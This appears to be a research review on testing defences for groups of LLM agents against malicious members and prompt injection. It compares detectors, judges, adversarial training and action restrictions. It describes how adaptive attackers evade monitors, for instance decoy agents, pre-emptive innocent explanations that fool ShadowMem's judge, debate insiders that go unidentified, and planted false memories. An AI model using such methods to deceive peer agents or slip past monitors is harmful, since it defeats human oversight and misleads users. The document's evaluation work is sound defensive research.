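A detector trained on labelled attacks can fail when the type of attack changes. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks. Its AUC, roughly the probability that a detector ranks a malicious agent as more suspicious than a benign one, was between 60% and 64%, depending on the network. Guessing gives 50%, and G-Safeguard scored 94% to 96% in the main tests, where it faced the same type of attack it was trained on.

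BlindGuard, the detector that they propose, learns only from discussions without an attack:

1. As in G-Safeguard, a text-embedding model turns each agent's reply into numbers. The detector combines them with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole group.
2. During training, the developers add random noise to the numbers of some benign agents to create artificial attackers. A neural network learns to give benign agents similar outputs and to keep the artificial attackers' outputs apart from them.
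3. In use, agent i receives the score sᵢ = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ), where zᵢ is the network's output for that agent and sim measures how similar two outputs are. The agents least like the rest of the group get the highest scores, and BlindGuard cuts the outgoing links of the top three.

Every test group contained exactly three malicious agents, and BlindGuard always flagged the right number of agents as a result. A variant that flagged any agent that scored above a fixed threshold performed similarly against prompt attacks but worse against memory attacks in two of the four networks.

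BlindGuard had an AUC of 73% to 79% on the memory attacks that G-Safeguard had not seen in training. BlindGuard's developers also tried one attack designed to evade the detector. They gave the malicious agents the correct answer and told them to defend the wrong one with reasoning similar to that for the correct one, so that their messages would look more normal. The table shows attack success rates after three rounds on commonsense questions from CSQA, with GPT-4o-mini agents.

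| Network | No defence, ordinary attack | G-Safeguard, ordinary attack | BlindGuard, ordinary attack | BlindGuard, adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 21.4% |
| Tree | 33.0% | 18.7% | 24.0% | 27.7% |
| Star | 50.3% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Random | 42.0% | 19.0% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

Miao and colleagues conclude that BlindGuard can isolate malicious agents even when their messages resemble normal ones. But the adaptive prompt did less harm than the ordinary attack in three of the four networks, so the extra test left their measured robustness unchanged. In the tree network, the test lowered measured robustness by nearly four points.

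The prompt may have been a poor attack. In the random network, BlindGuard's AUC was 75% under the ordinary attack and 78% under the adaptive prompt, so the new messages were no harder to detect. Yet the attack success rate fell from 30% to 21%, close to the 19% that remained when G-Safeguard identified nearly every attacker. Most likely, the new messages persuaded fewer agents, perhaps because they stayed too close to the argument for the right answer. Miao and colleagues do not report the prompt's success rate against an undefended group, which would have shown whether it was a poor attack.

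An attack that used a decoy was tested both with and without a defence. One malicious agent wrote something irrelevant to attract the detector's attention while the others argued for the wrong answer. Without a defence, this attack succeeded in 36% of cases in the star network, compared with 50% for the ordinary attack. With BlindGuard, it succeeded in 17%, a figure that is low partly because the attack was weaker to begin with.

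Most importantly, nobody revised the adaptive prompt after seeing how it performed, so it was a single guess about what the detector would miss. The search on ACI-Sentinel could discard variants that failed and build on those that worked. An attacker who knew BlindGuard's method could estimate suspicion scores for many drafts and send the most persuasive one with a low enough score.

BlindGuard, the detector proposed by Miao and colleagues, can miss malicious messages whose content overlaps heavily with the rest of the discussion. In one case they describe, the agents had to calculate the chance that a student would have to hand in his homework. Some malicious agents stayed on the subject and added plausible reservations, for instance that substitute teachers often collect homework anyway. BlindGuard can also accuse a benign agent that sets out its calculation in an unusual way. Miao and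 colleagues acknowledge that the detector may not be good enough against attacks carefully written to resemble normal messages, and they leave stronger defences to later work.

### A judge that blocked everything

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough adaptive test. Its defence, ShadowMem, protects a single agent that uses software tools rather than a group, but works much like a critic that takes notes. After each step, a memory manager records anything relevant to security. Before the agent acts, a judge reads these notes and approves or blocks the action.

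The notes are meant to catch attacks that split a harmful task into several harmless-looking steps. Finding a document, looking up a contact and sending an email are all normal office work, but together they can leak a confidential plan. In the main tests, a malicious user leads the agent through such a sequence.

A small language model, Qwen3-4B, serves as both the judge and the memory manager. In the trained version, the judge gets a reward of +1 for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one. The memory manager's main reward for its notes at step t is the sum of γ^(k−t) over all steps k from t onwards at which the judge decides correctly, with γ = 0.25. Notes that help with later decisions therefore also earn credit, but the later the decision, the smaller the credit.

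For the adaptive attacks, Wang and colleagues assumed the attacker knew ShadowMem's design, instructions and criteria. A language model repeatedly revised the attacker's messages to mislead the memory manager, the judge or both. This model could see which actions the judge had blocked, but not the notes or the judge's reasons.

| Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Original attack | Aimed at the memory | Aimed at the judge | Aimed at both |
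|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge and memory | 0% | 0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Trained judge without memory | 77.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Trained judge and memory | 94.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

The untrained version had the lowest attack success rate of the three under the original attack, but it stopped every attack by interrupting every task, including the legitimate ones. Adaptive attacks still succeeded against it. The memory manager often recorded the attacker's false claims in its notes as established facts, such as a claim that the security team had already approved the request. After reading those notes, the judge was more likely to approve harmful actions.

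After training, the memory manager recorded such claims as suspicious, so an attempt to influence the judge became evidence against the attacker. The success rate of attacks on the trained version rose only from 8.3% to 12.5% when the attacker targeted both parts. The figures are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests about 24 test cases. In that case, the rise would be one additional success.

Wang and colleagues then let the attacker read the judge's reasons after each refusal. With the original method of revising messages, the success rate stayed at 12.5%, even when the attacker could also read the notes. They then replaced that method with a coding agent built on GPT-5.5, a much more capable model. It succeeded in 16.7% of cases when it could read the judge's reasons and in 25% when it could also read the notes. The extra information helped only the more capable attacker, so a test with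 the original method alone would have suggested that keeping this information secret made no difference.

In a successful attack that Wang and colleagues describe, the coding agent stopped giving orders to the judge and the memory manager. Instead, it supplied an innocent explanation in advance for everything suspicious the notes were likely to record. ShadowMem accepted the explanation because nothing in the agent's own history could contradict it. Critics in a multi-agent system have the same difficulty when a malicious agent cites facts they cannot check. Better training cannot fully solve this problem if the critic has no independent source of information.

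### The monitor in the debate experiments

The insider that learned to persuade a group of debaters was also hard to identify. Ju and colleagues gave a monitor the question and full transcript of each finished debate and asked it to find the insider. The monitor was Qwen3.5-9B, the same model as the benign agents. It identified the insider in 13.0% of debates, whereas it identified P-RL, the strongest earlier attacker, in 58.7%. In 68.5% of debates, the insider both persuaded the benign majority of its wrong answer and went unidentified. The best earlier attacker on this measure did both in 36.9%.

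Attackers in these debates did not have to become more conspicuous to do more damage, which makes a detector less useful. ToMAP, which did the least damage of all the trained attackers, was the easiest to identify, at 59.6%, while the attacker that did the most damage was the hardest.

The choice of monitor may partly explain this. The insider was trained against a surrogate that imitated the benign agents, and the monitor runs on the same model as those agents. An argument that persuades the benign agents may well look sound to the monitor too, so this training may also have helped the insider evade the monitor. An agent also stands out less once the others have adopted its answer. An insider tuned to this monitor might be even harder to identify.

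The monitor also made many false accusations, naming an agent in 20.5% of debates with no attacker. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 13.0% for the insider, which counts only correct accusations. A monitor that accused one of four agents at random in 20.5% of debates would name the insider in about 5% of all debates, so the real monitor did somewhat better than that. A monitor that accused a random agent in every debate would find the insider 25% of the time, nearly twice as often as the real one, but it would be useless because it would also accuse an agent in every debate with no attacker.

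A detection rate therefore means little without the monitor's false-alarm rate. Ju and colleagues used the same monitor for every attacker, so the large gap between P-RL and the insider is good evidence that the insider is harder for this monitor to spot. The gap might be different for a monitor that made fewer accusations. Comparing the 13.0% with a figure from another study would be misleading if that study's monitor had a different false-alarm rate.

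False alarms matter even more when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 debates contain the learned insider. At the measured rates, the monitor would flag it in 13 of those debates and flag a benign agent in about 185 of the other 900. At most 7% of its flags would be correct, and fewer if it also flagged benign agents in some of the attacked debates. With P-RL as the attacker, the figure would be at most 24%. In either case, a developer who cut off every flagged agent would remove mostly benign ones.

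## Which defences have held against tailored attackers?

Filters, critics and detectors all have to identify the malicious agent or its messages. Developers can avoid that problem by training the benign agents so that a persuasive falsehood no longer changes their answers, or by restricting what any agent can send or do. Studies have reported low rates of damage with both approaches, but tested them against attackers of very different strength.

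### Training agents to keep their answers

Ju and colleagues turned their insider into a source of training data for the benign agents:

1. They ran the insider against the benign agents on training questions and saved what each agent had read before each of its replies.
2. For each reply, they looked up the answer that the same agent gave in the same round of a debate on the same question without an attacker.
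3. The benign agents' model then wrote four new replies to the attacked conversation, and eight more if none of the four gave that answer. Replies that gave it were labelled consistent and the others swayed.
4. Further training made the model more likely to write the consistent reply than the swayed one.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Let h be the conversation, r⁺ the consistent reply and r⁻ the swayed one. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ the probability that the original model gave to it. Training minimises the average of

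−log σ(β [log(π(r⁺|h)/π₀(r⁺|h)) − log(π(r⁻|h)/π₀(r⁻|h))]),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The value falls as the model comes to favour the consistent reply more strongly than the original model did. Ju and colleagues trained on 5,652 such pairs. The correct answer to the question appears nowhere in the procedure, so an agent that would have been wrong without an attack learns to stay wrong.

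The table gives the accuracy of the benign agents on the MMLU-Pro test questions.

| Benign agents | No attack | Full insider attack | P-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9% | 25.4% | 42.8% |
| After adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% | 68.1% |

The insider lowered the trained agents' accuracy by only 2.5 points, far less than it did for agents protected by any of the three filters. The result for P-RL is more surprising, because the agents had never trained on its messages, which are much longer than the insider's. The trained agents must have learned something more general than how to recognise one insider's style.

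The insider in this test was a later, stronger version of the one that supplied the training data. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain it against the new agents, which they list as a limitation. Its surrogate still imitated the original agents, so it planned against agents that were no longer taking part. The insider had already lost much of its advantage when it met some other models without retraining, and the adversarially trained agents are in effect another new model. The 68.8% therefore shows that the old attack stopped working. A new attack would need fresh logged debates, a new surrogate and another round of training. Based on the study's estimate for the original insider, about 3,000 logged debates and a similar number of live ones might be enough.

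### Do the trained agents still accept corrections?

An agent trained to hold its answer may also ignore peers who are right, and debate is of little use if agents never change their minds. The training labels partly guard against this. They come from the same round of a debate without an attacker, so if honest peers would have corrected an agent by the second round, the agent learns to give the corrected answer. But every training conversation contains an attacker, and an agent could reach most of the consistent answers just by giving less weight to all other agents.

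Ju and colleagues do not measure how often the trained agents accept a good correction. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%, so there was no large overall loss on these questions. The agents may still be stubborn, because an agent that ignores its peers misses some of their corrections but also avoids some of their honest mistakes, and the two effects can cancel out.

The agents do seem to have become less willing to defer. One of the three benign agents has a standing instruction to prefer other agents' answers to its own. If the average accuracy of the three fell by only 2.5 points under attack, that agent's accuracy fell by at most 7.5 points, unless the other two improved. The training seems to have largely overridden that instruction. This helps when the other agents include an insider, but a developer might want a junior agent to follow a more capable one.

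A direct test would compare, before and after training, how often agents that start with a wrong answer end with the right one. A harder version would add an agent that argues for the correct option as confidently as the insider argues for a wrong one. This would show whether the agents had learned to judge arguments, and so resisted only the insider, or had become stubborn and resisted both equally.

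### What happened in Go

Work on Go shows that an attacker retrained against its target can beat even a very strong system. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, although it plays poorly by ordinary standards and human amateurs can beat it. It steers the game towards positions in which KataGo misjudges whether a ring of its own stones is safe.

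Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was to train the program on hand-built positions resembling the known attack. The second was to repeatedly train a new attacker against the program and then the program against the attacker. The third was to change the neural network's design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with new versions of the same ring trick.

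Training on known attacks taught KataGo to avoid particular positions but did not remove the underlying weakness. Adversarial training in debate could fail in the same way. For instance, the agents might learn to distrust confident derivations and claims of consensus but still be misled by a careful, hesitant argument. The comparison is imperfect because the Go attackers could practise on an exact copy of their target for as long as their developers were willing to pay, whereas an insider in a working system may get only a few thousand debates. However, KataGo also had advantages that a group of small language models lacks. Go has fixed rules and a small set of legal moves, and KataGo started out far stronger than its attackers.

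### Attackers that learn alongside the defence

If training against a fixed set of attacks is not enough, a developer can keep training the attacker alongside the defence. Researchers call this co-evolution. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to groups of three agents built on small Qwen2.5 models. Its attackers try to make the group produce a harmful response rather than a wrong answer.

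The attackers first learn from about 4,000 jailbreak examples, because an attacker that starts with no skill would give the defenders nothing to learn from. Attackers and defenders then train at the same time by reinforcement learning. Leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting, an attacker receives −αs and a defender αs + βt, where s is +1 for a safe response and −1 for a harmful one, and t is +1 if the defender does its ordinary task correctly and −1 if it does not. In the first half of training α is 1 and β is 0.5, and in the second half α is 0.5 and β is 1. Without the task term, a defender could get the full reward by refusing every request.

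Each agent learns from the difference between its own reward and the average reward of its side. Without that shared average, training was unstable, and the defenders' responses became about 13% shorter over the last 50 steps. Pan and colleagues interpret the shorter responses as the defenders avoiding risk.

They tested the finished groups with three attacks. NetSafe gives one agent a malicious character, AutoInject inserts harmful text into messages between agents, and UserHijack alters the user's request. The table shows results for the larger model when all three agents can read one another's messages. They ran AutoInject and UserHijack on several sets of tasks, and the table gives the figures for science questions. The Inspector is the separate reviewing agent described earlier.

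| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Inspector | AdvEvo-MARL | Agents behaving unsafely, no defence | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetSafe | 33.7% | 3.0% | 0% | 43.1% | 2.6% |
| AutoInject | 31.3% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 43.7% | 29.5% |
| UserHijack | 29.3% | 16.6% | 11.1% | 49.0% | 28.5% |

Across all networks, attacks and tasks, the highest attack success rate against a co-trained group was 17.7%, compared with 42.6% against an untrained one. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most 3% with the smaller model and rose with the larger one. Co-training thus did roughly as well as the Inspector or better, without requiring an extra agent at every step.

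The results are less reassuring in the last two columns, which count the agents that behaved unsafely at any point, even if the group's final response was harmless. Under AutoInject and UserHijack, more than a quarter of the trained agents still behaved unsafely. With the smaller model, the share reached 50% in one test. A harmless final response is enough if the group only answers questions, but if its agents act on the world as they work, an unsafe intermediate step can cause harm.

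Pan and colleagues also trained a group against a fixed pool of attacks. The group co-trained with an evolving attacker had a 12% lower attack success rate than this group under NetSafe, but was only marginally better under the other two attacks. Most of the protection against those two therefore came from training on attacks, and letting the attacker evolve added little.

All three test attacks are static. Nobody trained a new attacker against the finished group, the step that defeated the defences in Go. The attackers' rewards fell during training, but this may be because the defenders became hard to beat or because the attackers stopped finding anything new. Training an attacker from scratch against the finished group would help show which explanation is right.

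### A defence tested on its own attacker

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, report a more demanding test, although their defender is a single agent that uses tools. Their attacker writes whole tasks, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data the tools return, and can hide an attack in any of them. The defender attempts each task several times. Each attempt scores +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average total across these attempts.

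A task that the defender fails every time is a success for the attacker but teaches the defender little, because no attempt was better than another. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task i, and σ̄ is the average of these values over the tasks built from the same starting point, the weight is

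wᵢ = 1 + λ(σᵢ − σ̄)/D,

where D is the largest distance of any σᵢ from σ̄ and λ sets the strength of the effect.

They isolate the effect of the evolving attacker more cleanly than *AdvEvo-MARL* does, because their fixed attacker also writes new tasks throughout training and differs only in that it stops improving. On Agent-SafetyBench, a public set of test cases, the attack success rate was 49.1% for the original agent, 31.0% after training against the fixed attacker and 22.9% when the attacker kept learning. Weighting the tasks lowered it further to 17.8%. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 6.2% with the full method, barely below the 6.7% with the fixed attacker.

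Those benchmarks are static, but Wang and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 100 starting points held out from training. The final attacker succeeded in 92.6% of cases against the original agent and still succeeded in 49.8% against the final defender. The defence would look much stronger if judged only by the 17.8% on the public benchmark, but the two sets of tasks differ, so the attacker's skill alone cannot explain the gap.

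The attacker improved in general, not only against one small model. Its success rate against GPT-5, which took no part in the training, rose from 12.3% to 22.5%. However, 49.8% is not the worst case for the final defender, because the attacker trained against a defender that kept changing and might do better if it continued training against the finished one.

### A detector that keeps learning

Detectors can keep learning too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *OpenEvoShield* that both attacks and ordinary behaviour change after a system goes into use, for example when agents receive new tools. Their detector learns about attacks ten times as fast as it updates what it treats as normal behaviour. It also flags anything that fits none of the attacks it knows.

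Zhang and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds of simulated use. New variants of known attacks arrived every five rounds from round 31, and entirely new kinds from round 71. The table gives the attack success rate for prompt attacks on commonsense questions from CSQA.

| Defence | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 65.3% | 73.8% |
| INFA-Guard | 23.3% | 45.8% | 62.5% |
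| INFA-Guard with continued training | 22.5% | 29.8% | 40.5% |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1% | 24.5% | 28.5% |

By the end, INFA-Guard, the detector that also looks for infected agents, gave little protection. This is direct evidence that a detector trained once goes out of date. However, INFA-Guard's first-phase figure of 23.3% repeats a result from its developers' own paper, so the starting points may not be strictly comparable. OpenEvoShield detected 61.8% of the new kinds of attack, compared with 3.1% for INFA-Guard, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of benign agents.

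The attacks changed on a schedule, regardless of what the detector did, so the experiment tests how the detector adapts to changing attacks rather than to an attacker who responds to it. Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive adversaries to future work. The detector also learns after each round from true labels showing which agents were malicious. A deployed system would seldom have those labels, and any attack that nobody noticed would be recorded as normal.

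A patient attacker might also try to gradually shift the defence's estimate of normal behaviour. OpenEvoShield moves the centre of that estimate a small fraction of the way towards each new observation. At the usual fraction of 0.0001, an attacker who held the same position every round would need about 7,000 rounds to move the centre halfway to that position. This slow rate offers some protection, but a 100-round experiment is far too short to test it.

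### Restricting messages and actions

Trained agents and learning detectors still have to judge messages, so an attacker can look for messages that they misjudge. Another approach limits what a deceived or malicious agent can do, without making the agents any harder to deceive.

*AgentSys* (2026) describes a main agent that passes each use of a tool to a separate worker agent. The worker reads the email, web page or file, and the main agent never sees the text. The worker can return only values in an agreed format, such as a date or a price, and an ordinary program discards everything else. Attacks succeeded in 0.78% of cases. When the attacker refined its text iteratively, the rate more than doubled to 2.06%, but this increase of 1.3 percentage points is far smaller than most that Nasr and colleagues found for filters and prompts.

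Progent restricts an agent's actions with a list of rules that state which tools it may use and with which arguments. A program checks each tool call against these rules before the call runs. For example, a rule might allow an agent to send email only to addresses in the user's contacts. In a retest from June 2026, Progent reduced the mean attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Because 4.2% is a mean, the most effective attack, which an informed attacker would choose, could have a much higher success rate.

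These restrictions do not require guessing what an attack will look like. With a filter, an attacker can search all possible texts for a bad message that the filter fails to recognise. A fixed format limits the messages an attacker can send, so a test can cover a larger share of them.

Suppose agents in a debate could send one another only the letter of their chosen option. With ten options and three rounds, a malicious agent that ignores the others has 1,000 possible sequences of messages, and a tester could try them all. One that reacts to the others' votes has more strategies, but it can still send only one of ten messages in each round. However it was trained, it could not send a fake derivation. Honest agents could not explain a mistake either, but this may be a small loss, since a plain vote did better than debate in Choi and colleagues' tests.

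The protection depends on how tight the restriction is. If the agreed format includes a free-text field, such as a summary of an email, an attacker can put an instruction or an argument there. If a language model writes the rules for each task, the attacker can target that model instead. Rules broad enough for every legitimate task will also allow some harmful actions, such as paying a forged invoice with the tool used for real ones.

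### False claims through a permitted channel

Restrictions on messages and actions do much less against false information in an allowed form. A worker asked for the price of a flight can return a wrong price, and the format check will accept it because it is a number. Similarly, a rule that lets an agent pay whichever account appears on an invoice does not help if the attacker has altered the invoice.

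In a debate, the attack consists entirely of false content. The insider that convinced a benign agent that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 12 sent a valid answer with a relevant argument, which is what the channel is meant to carry. The difficulty of telling such messages from legitimate ones may also explain why so many disruption attacks got past ACI-Sentinel.

The low rates for AgentSys and Progent are therefore evidence about hijacking, but offer little evidence about whether a group can still find the right answer when one member lies. To find it, the group needs either another source for the disputed fact, such as a second worker that looks up the price elsewhere, or benign agents that can check an argument for themselves. Training affects what agents believe, so it complements restrictions, which affect what happens if an agent believes something false.

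### How much a successful defence proves

The more effort went into breaking a defence, the stronger the evidence from its having held. If n independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. After 300 failures, that chance is probably below 1%. But at 1% per attempt, an attacker who can try 500 times has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with few attempts is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can make many. The calculation also covers only further attempts of the same kind, and a different method of search might succeed immediately.

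The attack success rate of 49.8% is probably closer to the true figure than the other results are, even though it looks the worst, because the attacker had trained against successive versions of the same defender. The trained debaters lost only 2.5 points of accuracy, but the insider they faced had practised on different agents. If someone retrained the insider on a few thousand debates with these debaters and accuracy stayed near 69%, that would be much stronger evidence than the original result. The retraining would take no more work than building the first insider did.

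## What should a robustness test use and report?

Some tests don't need an attacker retrained against the defence. A developer may only want to know how a group of agents performs when one member is unreliable, or whether a software update has reopened an old weakness. The developer can find out with less effort by using a fixed attacker.

### When a fixed attacker is enough

Accidental faults call for a fixed test because nobody adjusts them to the defence. A weak model or a badly written instruction can make an agent give wrong answers, but those errors don't become harder to catch once a critic starts checking them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* describes two ways to simulate such an agent. In AutoTransform, a language model rewrites the agent's instructions so that it does its usual job but makes subtle mistakes. AutoInject leaves the agent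 unchanged and inserts errors into its messages before other agents receive them, so the experimenter can set how many messages contain errors and how much of each message is wrong.

The experimenters put one faulty agent at a time into six systems, which they tested on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent compares the work of several others. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell most in programming (22.6%) and least in translation (4.7%). A developer can use such figures to decide where a group needs an extra check, but they don't measure what an attacker could do by choosing the errors.

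A group of agents can look less resilient after a model upgrade only because the simulated fault has become more reliable. In systems built on GPT-3.5, AutoTransform reduced performance by only 11.4%, partly because the faulty agents lost track of their instructions and stopped making mistakes. With GPT-4o, which follows instructions better, the loss was 18.2%. AutoInject, which doesn't depend on agents following instructions, caused similar losses with both models (12.1% and 11.3%).

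Fixed attacks are also useful for regression tests, in which a developer reruns a saved set of attacks after each change to the system. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how reliably saved attacks work. In their benchmark, an attacking language model has up to 15 rounds to make a defending model break a rule, for instance by revealing a password. They replayed each of 62 successful message sequences three times against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sequences worked in 67% of replays against the model they had originally beaten and 12% against the other two.

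About a third of the replays failed even though nobody had changed the defending model, so a developer should run each saved attack several times before declaring a weakness fixed. When a developer replaces the underlying model, a low success rate may only mean that the saved attacks don't suit the new model.

Where the attacks were found also affects comparisons between systems. Across all replays, attacks succeeded 61% of the time against Gemini, 19% against GPT-5.4 and 11% against Opus. When Jain and colleagues left out the attacks that had originally succeeded against the model being tested, the rates fell to 40%, 7% and 3%. The ranking stayed the same, but a set of attacks found mostly on one system will tend to make that system look worse than the others.

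A fixed attack is enough to show that a defence fails, as it did for five of the seven defences that Zhou and colleagues compared.

### Objections to strong attackers

One can object that a fully informed attacker is unrealistic. Someone who slips a single agent into a company's system may not know the filter's code or the other agents' instructions, and may never get thousands of practice debates. A developer who prepares for an attacker with all of these advantages may give up accuracy or speed for unnecessary protection.

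Strong attackers also require a lot of computation. The main experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* used about 26,000 language-model calls for 945 contests, roughly 14 times as many calls as a test that stopped after the first round. Reinforcement learning or a long search would require far more computation.

Results with a live attacker are also harder to reproduce, because the attacker writes new text each time and companies change the models they offer. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a merchant in a game must not give its goods away. Opus, attacking a Gemini merchant, failed in all five contests of the main experiment but succeeded in 10 of 15 in a later experiment. The difference could be due to chance, a change in one of the models, or both.

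These are good reasons to choose the attacker carefully and describe it fully, but not to test only with a fixed one. A tester can increase the attacker's knowledge in stages and report the attack's success rate at each stage. The attacker first knows only the task, then learns how the defence works, and finally also sees which messages the defence blocks. If the success rate stays low throughout, the result doesn't depend on which attacker is realistic. If it jumps at one stage, the defence depends on keeping the information added at that stage secret. The tests of ShadowMem, the defence that keeps notes for a judge, varied the attacker's information in this way.

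A tester can save resources by starting with the attacks that need the fewest and stopping as soon as one succeeds often enough to settle the question. Saved transcripts let other researchers confirm that the attacks succeeded, but not how the search found them. Larger samples make the estimated success rate more precise. In nine of the benchmark's combinations of task and model, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate was on average 57 percentage points wide with five contests per combination and 18 points wide with sixty.

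### A protocol for defended groups

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, propose a protocol for testing defences that restrict an agent's actions, such as Progent. Much of it applies equally to groups that debate, vote or review each other's work. Adapted to such groups, and with additions from the other studies, it has six steps:

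1. State the threat model. Narisetty and colleagues let the attacker control some of the text that the agent reads, know the defence and revise the attack, but not change the model or the program that enforces the rules. For a group, the tester should also state how many agents the attacker controls, where they sit in the network, which messages they can read before writing their own, and how many failed debates the attacker can afford.
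2. Switch the defence on while the attacker is searching or training, including in any surrogate.
3. Optimise the attack both to get past the defence and to do harm.
4. Try several kinds of attack, and report the most successful one as well as the average.
5. Report how the group performs with no attacker, with and without the defence, and how often the defence raises a false alarm.
6. Plot the attack success rate against the attack budget.

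In the third step, it is easy to optimise an attack for only half of the goal. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack that disguised a harmful action as routine, so that the language model writing Progent's rules would permit it. On average it succeeded less often than the standard attack, probably because the milder wording made the agent less likely to carry out the action. They acknowledge that the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. An automated search that scored both whether the rules permitted the action and whether the agent attempted it could have discarded the disguises that the agent ignored.

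A test should also run every attack against the undefended group, to check that the attack works at all. In one of the three task sets in the same study, the standard attack never succeeded even without Progent, because the agent read the injected instruction but only answered the user's question.

A robustness test that uses only one kind of attack can miss weaknesses that another kind would expose, as *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The benchmark contains 644 test cases in which an attack on a single agent unfolds over many steps. In some of them, the attacker controls only text that the agent finds while working. Using this text to add a harmful task to the user's own never succeeded against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but using it to plant false memories that the agent would retrieve later succeeded in 38.8% of cases.

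Robustness tests should include human attackers if the budget allows. Nasr and colleagues point out that in computer security, people find most of the best attacks and use automated tools mainly to help. Public competitions can recruit many human attackers. In one that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. None of the studies of debating groups covered here included a comparable competition.

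A live attacker can also show which weaknesses a defence fails to fix. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Across six tasks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 41% to 26%. In a task where the defender had to judge a conference paper by its reviewers' scores, attackers who had forged new scores succeeded in 13 of 45 contests before the change and in none after it. In a password-protection task, they succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change. The average would mislead a developer mainly concerned with passwords.

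### Performance without an attacker

Groups of language models often fail even without an attacker. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50, and gave the group up to 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer a particular number. In 600 games with no malicious agent, only 41.6% ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for agents built on Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Without a baseline, a tester who added a malicious agent to such a group and measured 40% agreement would blame the attacker for failures that happen anyway.

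The baseline has to include the defence, because a defence can itself do harm. In some groups, the agents' instructions mentioned that other members might be malicious, which is about the simplest defence a developer could add. With Qwen3-14B, groups that received this warning agreed in 59.1% of games, compared with 75.4% for groups that didn't, although every member was honest.

Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones. The groups reached agreement less often, mainly because games ran out of time. The honest agents seldom settled on an invalid number. A test that counted only wrong answers would have shown almost no damage, so a report should give wrong answers and missing answers separately.

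The study used only one attacker strategy and ran 25 games for each number of malicious agents. If a group agrees in 15 of 25 games, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%. With samples this small, differences of a few percentage points between settings could easily be due to chance.

For agents that do useful work, *PIPETTE*, by He and colleagues, measures benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, and utility under attack, the share of the user's tasks it completes during one. If the defence includes a detector, the tester should measure its false-alarm rate at the same threshold as the attack success rate. Otherwise a developer could report few successful attacks at a strict threshold and few false alarms at a lenient one.

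How a test counts crashes can change its results too. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which teams wrote attacking and defending programs for the same language model. Of the 4,277 wins recorded for attackers, 838 came from contests in which the defending program had crashed, timed out or returned an error. The attack success rates of the best and worst defending programs were 44.7 percentage points apart with those contests included and 26.5 points apart without them. Whether a crash should count as a success for the attacker depends on the threat model. It should count if the attacker wants to stop the work and caused the crash, but not if the server was just overloaded.

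The definition of success needs the same care. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes in the 945 contests of their main experiment. They counted 152 when they searched each entire response for forbidden content, including passages in which the defender was refusing a request. Some of the extra cases were real leaks, but in others the defender had only repeated what the attacker had written.

### Success against attack budget

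The contests in *Adaptive Adversaries* also show how much a single-attempt test can miss. After each round, the attacker reads the defender's response and tries again, while the defender starts afresh with no memory of earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues scored the same contests as if they had ended earlier. The table gives the attack success rate against each defender, averaged over three attacking models:

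| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

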